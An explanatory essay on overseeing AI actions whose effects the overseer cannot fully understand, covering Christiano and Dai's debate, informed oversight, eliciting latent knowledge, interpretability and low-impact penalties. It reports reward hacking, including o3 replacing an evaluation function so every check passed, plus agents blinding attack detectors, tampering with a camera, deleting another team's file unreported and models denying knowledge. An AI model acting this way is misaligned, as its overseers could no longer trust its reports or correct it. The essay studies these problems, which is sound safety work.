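# Can an AI be restricted to actions whose effects its overseer understands?

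## The rule and the objection to it

As well as answering questions, AI systems now edit files, run programs, send messages and change settings on live computer systems on people's behalf, and somebody has to decide which of these actions to allow. One simple safety rule is to approve an action only if you understand its effects. The rule is appealing because an AI that can do only what its supervisors understand should not be able to surprise them with something terrible.

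Paul Christiano, who has written about supervising very capable AI, objects that the rule's meaning is unclear. Any action has some effects that a supervisor understands and some that they don't, and nobody can rule out effects they have never thought of. If that is right, the rule either forbids every action or needs a further idea to make it usable.

### Overseers, actions and rewards

An AI's overseer is the person or team, sometimes helped by other software, that judges the AI's proposed actions. An action is anything the AI does that its surroundings can respond to, such as a command typed into a terminal, a chess move or a reply to a customer. The overseer can allow or block an action. It can also give the action a score, called the reward, which is used in a training procedure called reinforcement learning. The AI tries many actions, and the training adjusts it so that the kinds of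 action that earn high rewards become more likely.

In chess the reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. A task like "keep my company's computers running well" has no such simple formula. Christiano pictures an overseer who considers one action *a* at a time and works out its reward R(*a*). Much of what matters about an action happens long afterwards, and training can't wait decades to see how each decision turned out. So R(*a*) has to include a forecast of what the action will lead to and a judgement of how good that would be. The overseer may look at the immediate results first, but has to predict the later ones, and those predictions can be wrong.

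Training reinforces behaviour that exploits errors in the reward as readily as behaviour the designer intended. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines reward hacking as achieving a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes a clear case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 had to write code for programming-contest problems, and a script scored the code by calling an evaluation function. The model replaced that function with one that always reported success, submitted a trivial program, and received a perfect score.

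Developers mostly deal with such behaviour by changing the reward after somebody notices the trick, so that the AI no longer gains from it. Farquhar and colleagues call this patching. It works for o3's dummy function, which anyone reading the code can spot, but not for a trick that nobody notices.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave thirteen leading models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. In December 2026 the safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker with its own reward-hacking test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of the scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The low figures are good news, but such a test can count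 only the hacks its designers knew how to recognise. Restricting an AI to actions whose effects its overseer understands is meant to deal with the hacks they didn't.

### Approval-directed agents

In a 2014 essay, Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents, whose actions depend directly on what an overseer would think of each one. Most writers on AI safety at the time assumed machines that pursue goals, and asked how to give them agreeable ones. Christiano instead described an AI, Arthur, that estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

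Arthur therefore does something only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less capable of the two determines how good the decisions are. In chess, for example, even if Arthur is a far stronger player than Hugh, it will pass over a winning move whose point Hugh cannot see, because Hugh would rate that move poorly.

Christiano thought the restriction was often worth its drawbacks because it tolerates mistakes. Suppose Hugh, the overseer, is feeling apathetic and rates everything carelessly. Arthur, the AI, then behaves half-heartedly, and Hugh will probably notice and fix the problem. A machine with a slightly wrong goal of its own is worse, because hiding the error helps it reach that goal.

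The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge. He thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates a detour 0.999 even when the bridge is sound, because it adds only ten minutes, the detour has the higher expected rating and Arthur takes it.

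In the same essay, Christiano pointed out a weakness that better scales do not fix. Hugh might rate an action highly *because* he does not understand it, and an agent that searches for whatever Hugh rates highest may well find such actions. The obvious patch is the rule that Hugh should mark down anything he does not understand.

### A payroll database

A hypothetical case with made-up numbers illustrates the difficulty. An AI has four options for speeding up a company's slow payroll database. The table gives the visible value of each option, which is the benefit the overseer can foresee or measure, on an arbitrary scale. It also gives the share of human administrators who would choose each option if the job were theirs.

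| Option | Visible value | Share of administrators | Hidden cost | Value after hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the database | 40 | 50% | 0 | 40 |
| Rebuild an index (the lookup table used to find records) | 70 | 35% | 0 | 70 |
| Make an unfamiliar configuration change | 90 | 5% | 100 | −10 |
| Carry out a large migration that staff follow line by line | 80 | 10% | 0 | 80 |

The migration is the best option, but the configuration change speeds up payroll the most. The configuration change also damages the backups, which nobody will discover until they need one. Hugh, the overseer, sees only the first two columns of numbers. If he rates actions by their visible value, Arthur will make the configuration change and leave the company worse off than if Arthur had done nothing.

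Agents already do things like this. In one of the Gray Swan scenarios that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Anyone who checked only the free space would have concluded that the agent had done the job well.

### Dai's proposal and Christiano's reply

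Christiano and Wei Dai examined the rule closely in the comments under Christiano's post "Thoughts on reward engineering". Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, and has long taken part in debates about AI safety. They discussed an AI that defends a computer network and whose overseer rewards it when there seems to have been no attack. The AI therefore searches for actions that will lead the overseer to conclude that no attack took place, such as disabling the tools that detect attacks.

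Dai asked why the overseer could not give a low rating to any action whose rationale it did not understand. This would limit the AI to the overseer's level. Dai thought that acceptable, because Christiano's larger plan was to keep strengthening the overseer with help from earlier versions of the AI.

Christiano first answered that the rule excludes actions that work well for reasons too hard for the overseer to find. A restriction's capability cost is the useful results an AI gives up because the restriction forbids or discourages the actions that produce them. Christiano cares about this loss chiefly because developers compete. A restricted AI is competitive if it performs about as well as an unrestricted one of similar cost. If it doesn't, many developers will be tempted to use the unrestricted one.

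Dai then explained that "understand" had a weaker meaning than Christiano supposed. The overseer only has to see for themselves that the action is good, even if they cannot state a reason. The AI's whole explanation might be a suggestion to look at the results.

Christiano had two replies to this. The first was that if good results are enough to justify an action, the overseer faces the original problem again, because the AI may have information about why the action is bad even though it looks good. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same problem. When an AI follows a strategy that no human understands, it may have found something good people had missed, or it may have reached an unfamiliar situation where the reward is wrong. People cannot in general tell which has happened.

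The other reply concerns the wording of the rule. Christiano did not see what it would mean to accept only actions "that we understand", because any real action may have "lots of consequences we understand and lots we don't", and the overseer cannot rule out consequences they don't understand. If an action is unacceptable for a reason the overseer does not grasp, the overseer cannot know to mark it down.

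Dai next suggested that overseers ask themselves how much they would approve of the action if they had come up with it. They would sometimes approve of actions with bad consequences they hadn't foreseen, but they would make the same mistakes if they decided everything unaided. People run databases, hospitals and governments without understanding every effect of what they do, so why hold an AI to a stricter standard?

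This is a good argument, and Christiano's answer depends on where the proposed action comes from. People who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work. The exceptions are lucky finds and the products of a very powerful search, and Christiano finds powerful searches frightening whoever runs them. In the payroll case, one human administrator in twenty would stumble into the configuration change, while an AI that picks the action with the highest visible value would make it every time. The overseer knows equally little about the backups in both cases, but the AI's search leads it to the action where that ignorance does the most harm.

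Dai was not fully persuaded, and pointed out that people fall into the same trap. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try various defences and end up relying heavily on one that happens to mislead the detector into reporting "no attack". Dai is right that this can happen without an AI, but an AI in training can try far more options than a person, and appearances can decide among them far more strictly. Dai's test, judging the action as if it were one's own idea, is therefore a reasonable standard for the sort of actions people come up with, but it gets weaker as the search behind the proposal gets stronger.

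Another participant in the discussion described a starker case, in which an agent searches all possible plans for one that serves some harmful aim and also looks fine to the overseer, with an ordinary explanation. Penalising confusing actions does not protect against this agent, because its plans are not confusing. Dai answered that further training should favour a similar agent that puts more weight on looking good and less on the harmful aim, until the harmful aim disappears. The reply was that this is true in theory, but reinforcement learning in practice does not reliably find the best-scoring agent, so it may stop at a bad one.

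Christiano's own solution is what he calls informed oversight, in which the overseer knows whatever the AI knows about how good an action is. This replaces the rule with a more demanding requirement.

### Three readings of "understand"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "understand", whose meaning shifted during the exchange. The rule could require the overseer to understand every effect of an action, to understand why the action works, or only to be able to see that the action is good. These requirements would permit very different sets of actions.

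Christiano's objection defeats the reading that requires **understanding every effect**. Even the restart, the mildest option on the list, can have effects that the administrator doesn't foresee. The administrator knows that users will lose their connection for a minute and that the database will come back faster. But the restart may also interrupt a report that somebody in accounts had left running, and set off an alarm that wakes an engineer. Those effects have further effects, with no natural end. This reading permits an action only if the overseer has foreseen all of its effects. Practically no action in the real world meets that condition, and if one did, nobody could tell, because examining the effects the overseer has foreseen can't show that there are no others.

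Refusing to act also has effects, and the overseer cannot list them any more completely than the effects of acting. If the AI leaves the database slow, for example, wages may be late, which would have further effects. A rule that forbids any option with unknown effects therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing, unless someone stipulates that inaction is exempt.

The overseer's job is harder when AI agents carry out long tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions they might take or every way they might fail. Four options at each of ten steps give more than a million possible sequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that as chains of actions grow longer, humans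 cannot approve each action, let alone trace all its effects.

A natural repair is to require the overseer to understand only the effects that matter. The overseer then needs a reason to believe that the unforeseen effects are too minor to matter, but cannot examine those effects one by one without knowing what they are. The reason has to come from some other feature of the action, such as that it changes very little, that most administrators would do it, or that people have done it many times without trouble. A measurable property used in place of "understood" is a stand-in. One has to argue separately that a given stand-in is a good guide, because an action can be small, common or well precedented and still do damage that nobody foresaw.

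**Understanding why the action works** is closer to Dai's opening question, and is probably what most people have in mind when they first hear the rule. This reading permits many actions. An administrator can explain that rebuilding an index helps because the database no longer has to search through everything to find one employee's record. It also blocks the configuration change until someone can explain the improvement.

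Such an explanation covers only how the action produces its benefit, and the harm may lie elsewhere. Suppose an engineer works out that the configuration change speeds up payroll by keeping more of the data in memory. That could be a correct and complete explanation of the 90 points even though the backups were still failing. It is also unclear how deep an explanation has to go. Few administrators could say what the storage hardware does when they rebuild an index, but it would be odd to forbid them to rebuild one for that reason.

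Dai turned out to mean that the overseer must **be able to see that the action is good**. This is the most lenient of these requirements, and what it allows depends heavily on when the overseer looks. An overseer who looks afterwards would pass the configuration change, because they can see that payroll is faster but not that the backups are damaged. An overseer who looks beforehand has to rely on a forecast, and a cautious one might well refuse the change because it is unfamiliar.

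Yet overseers often expect an action to turn out well because similar actions have done so before, without knowing why. Christiano considers this kind of reasoning too important to simply leave out. Overseers who refuse to use it give up many good actions, but if they use it, they again risk approving actions with hidden failures, since the earlier successes may only have looked like successes. For example, if three configuration changes each damaged the backups without anyone noticing, overseers would count all three as successes and expect a fourth to be safe.

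So the lenient reading forbids much less, but it allows any action that looks good to the overseer, which includes every successful reward hack.

Anyone who wants to keep the rule has to give it a meaning somewhere between these, and any attempt raises two questions. The first is whether it picks out the understood part of an action, meaning the effects that the overseer can foresee and judge, or only a stand-in for it. The second is how much capability it gives up. In the payroll case, a restriction that blocked the configuration change but allowed the migration would give up 10 points of visible value and leave the company 90 points better off. A restriction so tight that it allowed only the restart would also save the backups, but it would give up half of what the migration would have achieved.

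## An overseer who knows whatever the AI knows

Informed oversight, Christiano's replacement for the rule, requires the overseer to know everything relevant that the AI knows about an action. If an AI that defends a network has worked out that an action will blind the attack detector, the overseer must know that too, and can give the action a lower score. If neither of them knows that the action will also wake an engineer at night, the overseer still meets the requirement. This avoids the objection that nobody can list all of an action's effects, because the AI can't list them either.

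### Paying an agent for its best effort

In Christiano's setup, an agent A receives an input x, such as a request, and produces an output y. An overseer B examines both and gives a reward B(x, y). The output also has a true value U(x, y), which is how good it is for B's purposes. Training searches for a version of A that earns high rewards, and the aim is for A to do as well as it can on U.

This can still work when B's rewards are wrong. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) requires the reward to be an "efficient estimate" of U relative to A. Roughly, A must be unable to predict which outputs B overrates. Suppose B's ratings of database work are off by up to 20 points in either direction. If A can't tell which ratings are too high, its best policy is to choose the work it believes is best, but if it can tell, it can get a higher reward by choosing overrated work.

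### Why a smarter overseer can still fail

Even an overseer smarter than the AI may not know everything the AI knows, because the AI may have had thoughts while working out its answer that the overseer never has.

Christiano gives the example of plagiarism. B asks A for an original critical essay and gives it access to a large library, but B has time to check only a small fraction of the books. If A copies its essay from an obscure book, A knows which one it used, while B may not know which to check, even if B is a better critic and a faster reader.

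A more artificial example in jessicat's entry isolates the difference in knowledge. It uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do forwards and practically impossible to reverse. A standard one is SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 256 ones and zeros. B wants a random string that does not come from putting a short input beginning with 111 through the function. An honest A flips a coin 256 times and writes down the results. A dishonest A makes up a hidden input beginning with 111, runs the function on it and hands over the output. Both strings look random, and B can only tell them apart by trying the possible inputs. If the hidden input has 100 further binary digits, there are about 10^30 possibilities, too many to try. So B has to give both strings the same reward, although A knows which kind it produced.

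B can sometimes solve the problem by asking A to show its work. If B had wanted a string that *does* come from an input beginning with 111, A could reveal the input and B could check it immediately. Likewise, an agent that fills in part of a Sudoku can show that its numbers are right by producing the whole grid. A commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same entry, points out that the random string is different because only bad behaviour has a short proof. An agent that has cheated holds that proof and has a strong incentive to hide it. Realistic decisions have arguments on both sides, and the overseer has trouble getting the arguments against what the agent did.

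B could instead look at A's thought processes as well as its output. This would give B all the information A had, but only if B can understand how A thinks.

### Rare checks and large penalties

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders tries to make oversight work with a much less informed overseer. B does not have to catch most offences if the penalty for those it catches is large enough. Jeremy Bentham made the same point about criminal punishment in 1789.

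In the plagiarism case, B could pick a few books at random and compare them with the essay. Suppose this exposes one copied essay in 1,000, and that copying gains A one point. A penalty of 10 points then lowers A's score by only a hundredth of a point on average, so A still benefits from copying. To outweigh the gain on average, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection, which here is about 1,000 points.

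Penalties of this size distort the behaviour of an agent that isn't sure whether it is breaking the rules. A might write something that happens to resemble a book it never opened. Critics have written so much about Shakespeare that an essay on him is more likely to match something in the library, so A would rather write about an obscure blog post, even if B would get more from the Shakespeare essay. A also gains by choosing work in which any offence would be hard to detect. Saunders would correct for this by basing each penalty on the chance of detection for that action. B then needs to know that chance, or at least a lower bound on it. If B assumes 1 in 1,000 and the truth is 1 in 100,000, the 1,000-point penalty lowers A's score by only a hundredth of a point on average, and copying becomes worthwhile again.

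Training makes this worse because reinforcement learning adjusts an AI according to the rewards it actually receives. If 1 in 1,000 cheats is detected, an AI that has cheated 500 times still has about a 61% chance of never having been penalized, in which case training has reinforced the cheating 500 times. Saunders assumes that the agent models the reward scheme correctly and so can work out that cheating loses reward on average.

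The scheme also works only if some possible check would expose the offence. In the library example, that check is looking at the book A copied from. On a live computer system, it might be a test that nobody has thought of. The overseer then again doesn't know what to look for, so the probability of detection is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter the offence.

### Defining what a program knows

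If chance inspections aren't enough, B has to know what A knows, which requires a definition of what it means for a computer program to know something. Christiano attempts one in *Towards formalizing universality*, from early 2019.

Christiano starts with ways of ascribing beliefs. This is easy for the overseer, since one can ask it questions and take its answers at face value. An AI might not answer honestly, or might not use words at all, so other methods are necessary. One can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its move that it expects a certain line of play to favour black. One can also look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If it returns 1 for some number, and would have returned 0 had the number not been prime, then in a sense it knows the number is prime. Different methods will ascribe different beliefs to the same program. Christiano doesn't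 choose among them, and requires the overseer's beliefs to be better informed than those that *any* reasonable method ascribes to the AI.

"Better informed" can't mean more accurate on every question. People who learn a true fact will still revise some of their other estimates in the wrong direction, and a poor forecaster sometimes guesses right. Christiano therefore brings in a judge, who compares the overseer with the AI. From the judge's point of view, the overseer's beliefs dominate the AI's if

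E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ.

X is any quantity whose value stays within fixed limits. For example, it might be 1 if somebody attacked the network and 0 if nobody did. E is the judge's expectation of a quantity, meaning the average value the judge would predict for it. E¹ is the overseer's expectation and E² is the AI's, so E¹[X] is the overseer's estimate of X. Φ is information about what the overseer and the AI believe, and the vertical bar means "given". "Nice" means roughly that Φ is simple to state and leaves the estimates a little room for error.

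The left side is therefore the judge's estimate of X after hearing about the other two sets of beliefs. The right side is what the judge, having heard the same things, expects the overseer's estimate to be. When the two sides are always equal, the judge defers to the overseer, whatever the judge hears about the AI.

For example, suppose the judge learns that the overseer puts the chance of an attack at 10% and the AI puts it at 90%. The right side is 0.1. If the judge raises their own estimate to 60% because they think the AI has noticed something the overseer missed, the left side is 0.6 and the condition fails. If the judge stays at 10%, the condition holds in this instance, and the judge must think the overseer already took account of whatever led the AI to 90%. When the condition holds for every X and every Φ, and for every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the AI, the overseer has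 epistemic dominance over the AI.

No single overseer can epistemically dominate every program, since somebody can always write a more sophisticated program. Christiano therefore lets the overseer become more powerful along with the program it judges. B[C] is the overseer that judges a computation C. (He writes A[C], but A is already the agent here.) The family of overseers is ascription universal if B[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. He hopes B[C] would need to be only slightly more powerful than C. In the practical version, B[C] can also use C as a hint, for instance by inspecting a neural network's internal calculations throughout training.

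Good behaviour follows from dominance. B's reward for each action is the value it expects that action to have, so if A prefers one action to another because the reward is higher, B must expect it to be better. The judge trusts B's estimates over A's, so the judge expects it to be better too. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a computer design with a secret weakness for an attacker to use. If the weakness will work, B knows about it and can reject the design.

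### Knowing the facts without following the method

Dai asked whether an overseer would have to take an AI apart and understand it fully, or only enough to be sure it was not up to something malign. Christiano answered that the overseer has to understand what facts the model "knows", but does not have to fully understand what it is doing.

Christiano's example was linear regression, the standard way to find the straight-line formula that best fits some data. An administrator might use it to predict payroll processing time from the number of employees. Christiano thinks linear regression probably involves no knowledge that its user lacks, although running it is much easier than designing the formula by hand. The administrator could therefore meet the requirement without being able to explain how the software solves its equations.

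Larger systems are much harder. Suppose a program searches through many smaller programs and keeps one that labels photographs well. The chosen program may rely on a curve that tends to appear in pictures of dogs. Its record of labeling photographs well gives the judge a reason to trust that clue, so the overseer has to know about the curve and everything that follows from it. Christiano also imagined a program that predicts events by simulating a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the overseer has to recover facts about them from a description of particles. He hoped that a careful reasoner could find the right translation, but did not think any of his practical designs would be universal without further mechanisms.

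### What the definition leaves open

Much depends here on the word "reasonable", which Christiano calls the biggest source of informality in *Towards formalizing universality*. He suggests as a guide that the method of ascribing beliefs should not itself do the difficult reasoning. For example, suppose a program prints "yes" in reply to everything. If someone asks it whether a difficult theorem is true and credits it with knowing the theorem, all the mathematics has come from that person.

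A commenter objected that this kind of problem arises everywhere, because observers can't infer a program's beliefs from its behaviour without first assuming how rational it is, so they partly decide what it believes. Replying to a different question, Christiano argued that ascribing silly beliefs to a program does no harm, because a belief makes dominance hard to achieve only if the program did real work that made the belief accurate. This seems right about silly beliefs, but it doesn't settle the important cases, where two sensible methods disagree about whether an AI knows that an action is harmful.

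The definition also depends on who the judge is. The overseer has to know every fact the judge knows, because otherwise the judge would sometimes prefer their own opinion to the overseer's. As another commenter noted, a judge who has just thought of a random number can't defer to anyone about that number. So an overseer might dominate an AI from the point of view of the engineers who built it, but not from the point of view of a user who knows or believes other things.

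More seriously, a judge can trust an overseer who doesn't deserve it. Christiano accepts this. He thinks that if nobody has reason to expect the AI to trick the overseer, the original argument for worrying no longer applies, even though something bad may still happen. That is a fair standard for a research programme but would be a poor test for a finished system, because an overconfident judge makes the test easier to pass.

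### When the overseer can safely decide

A result from game theory supports the idea that it is enough for the overseer to know what the AI knows. The off-switch game is a mathematical model in which an AI can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. In the original version, the person knows everything the AI knows, and the AI can always wait without loss. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, AAAI 2025) changes the model so that each side can know things the other doesn't.

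In one of their examples, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI writes code that suits one version or the other, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
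| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks for permission, the person learns nothing about the code from its request. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The average payoff over the four combinations is 1. The pair can do better if the AI runs old-style code without asking and asks only about the new style. The person then knows that a request means new-style code, and refuses it on version 1.0, where it would have crashed the computer. The average payoff rises to 7/4. So an AI can have a reason not to ask even when the person is perfectly rational and they both have the same goals.

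That reason disappears when the person already knows everything useful that the AI has observed. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can then leave every decision to the person and the pair still gets the best possible payoff. This holds even if the person doesn't know the full state of the world, which is what informed oversight needs. The theorem also shows that an AI that knows everything the person knows never has to ask.

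Giving the overseer more information, but still less than the AI has, can backfire by leading the AI to ask about less of its code. In a variant of the game with three software versions, the AI always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the whole number, the best payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the AI must stop asking about one of its two kinds of code to achieve it.

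The model assumes a single round, no penalty for consulting the person, and a goal that both sides share. The shared goal is a large assumption, since an AI that hacks its reward doesn't share it. The model's person is also perfectly rational and draws every conclusion the evidence supports, whereas a real overseer may have all of the AI's data without understanding it. Garber and colleagues show that an AI that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer. This raises the question of how a real overseer can get an AI to tell them what it knows.

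### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned that question into a research problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on AI alignment theory. They imagine an AI that operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video looks just as good.

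The AI seems to know about the tampering, since otherwise it could hardly have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. If people could ask it whether the diamond was really there and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions. People train it on simple cases where they are sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest in the hard ones. But two very different reporters would pass this training. One, the direct translator, finds where the AI's own model places the diamond and reports it in human terms. The other, the human simulator, answers with whatever a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers. When the video doesn't show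 the tampering, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. If people make any mistakes in the training data, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator, because it copies those mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 researchers would have made significant progress towards either solving the problem or understanding why it is hard. The clearest result on why it is hard came in June 2026.

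In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent the world as a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which ones influence which. The AI's developers can observe some of these variables, and the rest are called latent. The simplest example in the paper is an AI that answers questions about weather reports, which give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. The developers can reward correct answers about rainfall, but they can't directly reward correct answers about sunshine because they have nothing to check them against.

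They prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback in training is correct. An AI that gives the answers its evaluators would accept can earn the same rewards as one that reports its beliefs, and then answer differently when conditions change.

This rules out a guarantee of success, though training may still succeed. The theorem doesn't establish how often ordinary training would produce a dishonest AI, and Friedl and colleagues also identify circumstances in which correct feedback does give an AI an incentive to be honest. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes one attempt to make honesty more likely. During training, the model learns to respond to evaluators of varying quality, given a signal for how good the oversight is. In use, its developers set that signal to indicate an ideal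 evaluator and hope that the model will draw on knowledge no actual evaluator had. It is hard to find out whether it does so in cases nobody can check.

### Reading a model from the inside

The theorem doesn't cover methods that examine what happens inside an AI, and much of the experimental work of 2025 and 2026 uses such methods. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between reading words and producing them. If researchers could translate these into English, an overseer might learn what the model knows without relying on its answers.

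To test such methods, researchers need models whose secrets are already known to the researchers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One family, for instance, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the techniques that worked best supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, without looking inside the model.

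Internal methods have since caught up with external ones on tests of this kind. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that answer questions about another model's activations. These models beat all earlier internal methods on the secret-keeping tests, and matched or beat the best external methods on two tests out of three.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method for explaining a model's activations without examples of correct explanations. One model describes an activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the two together, so descriptions that leave out too much do badly. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as turning the thoughts of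 its model Claude into text.

The best evidence that these descriptions contain latent knowledge comes from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In one test, a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. The researchers worded the question 32 ways and gave the model either the essay or descriptions of a few of its activations from reading the essay. Across the test's tasks, it was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. So the model's activations held information that it failed to use when given the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that describing how a retrained model's activations differ from the original's revealed a secret word in most of the models tested. The method did not yet match the best alternatives at detecting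 models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned.

Researchers can check the answers in all these tests, but an overseer facing an unknown harm has no answer to check against. It is also unclear when a description shows a belief. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the descriptions showed Claude registering that it was in an evaluation on 26% of problems from a standard coding test, against under 1% of real conversations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the supporting experiments don't establish that the model believes it is being evaluated. An activation that encoded only the artificial wording of a prompt, or the usual formatting of a test, would have behaved the same way. This is Christiano's unsolved question of what counts as a reasonable ascription, which now affects how people interpret real measurements.

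*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can leave an activation oracle with blind spots for particular concepts. An overseer who relied on such an oracle could miss the information they had built it to reveal.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now spends most of its effort on other work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, describes a plan to calculate from a network's internal structure how often it would do something catastrophic, without waiting for an example. The plan involves watching the network throughout training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nothing can be learned from its finished code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's workings were that obscure, examining it only after training would be hopeless.

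The part of ARC's work closest to the diamond problem is a tool to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. Nobody has yet stated that idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and it is mostly "on the back burner". Five years after the 2021 report, researchers can often recover secrets they planted themselves, but they can't show that an AI has told them everything relevant.

### What such an overseer would cost

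In principle, this proposal gives up very little capability, because when an AI knows that an unusual action is good, the overseer knows it too and can approve. Most of the cost comes from running the overseer, who must know at least as much as the AI and will probably be more expensive to run.

Christiano's answer is to consult the overseer less often. Suppose judging an action takes ten times the resources the AI uses to produce it. Judging every action would multiply the resources needed for training by eleven, while judging one in a hundred would add only 10%. He also thinks even a tenfold slowdown could be less of a setback than giving up reinforcement learning. Dai doubted whether an AI trained this way would keep up with one trained on a simple reward that is easy to compute, since it could try fewer actions and would have a more complicated target to learn. Nobody can settle this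 without building the overseer. Occasional judgements are enough only for training. If the overseer must approve each action before the AI takes it, every action requires the full resources of a judgement.

In the payroll case, the outcome depends on what the AI knows about the backups. Suppose the AI has worked out that the configuration change is fast because the database stops saving records that the backups need. The overseer then knows this too and rates the change at −10, so the AI does best by proposing the migration, worth 80. The company avoids the damage and gives up nothing it would have wanted. But suppose the AI has only learned that changes of this type make databases faster. Neither the AI nor the overseer knows about the backups, and the overseer may well approve the change at its visible value of 90. Examining the whole training process might not help either. If training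 favoured the change purely because payroll ran faster afterwards, the system may contain no information about the backups.

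## Low-impact measures: allowing only small side effects

Informed oversight fails in the payroll case if neither the overseer nor the AI knows about the backups. Another approach is to keep an action's effects small, without requiring anyone to know all of them. An AI that changes very little can't do much damage, even of kinds its overseer would never have foreseen. The overseer could then approve an action because it leaves the world almost unchanged.

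A side effect is a change in the world that the task did not call for. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe avoiding side effects as the "do nothing else" part of an AI's instructions, and acknowledge that it is hard to formalise. The approach is attractive because designers don't have to list the possible harms in advance. They still have to define a small change, which requires a way of measuring change and a baseline world to compare the actual one with.

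### Comparing with a world where the AI is off

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from goals that are harmless in a weak AI and dangerous in a powerful one. "Filter spam in this account", for instance, is compatible with shutting down the internet. Designers can add exceptions to the goal, but the list has to grow with the AI's abilities. Armstrong and Levinstein would instead have the AI maximise

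U = u − μR

where u is how well it does the task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. They put a ceiling on u that the AI can get close to without much difficulty, so that it can't justify an enormous impact by doing the task slightly better. R has no ceiling.

Their baseline is the world in which the AI never gets switched on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine sending the activation signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X mean that the signal gets through and ¬X that it doesn't. The AI has a low impact if the world given X is much like the world given ¬X.

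Taken literally, this is impossible. Any action, or any failure to act, moves particles around, and the differences compound over time. Christiano's objection that nobody can list all of an action's effects has the same source. Armstrong and Levinstein reply that only important changes matter, and that a coarse description of the world would be enough to reveal them. It might record the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and millions or billions of other variables. Two worlds with the same readings count as the same. If V is one complete set of readings, the penalty is

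R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where P(V | X) is the probability of those readings if the AI is on. The AI estimates both probabilities for each possible set of readings and pays for the largest gap. If some set of readings has a 2% chance with the AI off and a 30% chance with it on, R is at least 0.28. Armstrong and Levinstein call this "twenty billion questions". They hope that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of the readings, even if nobody can guess how it would go about it.

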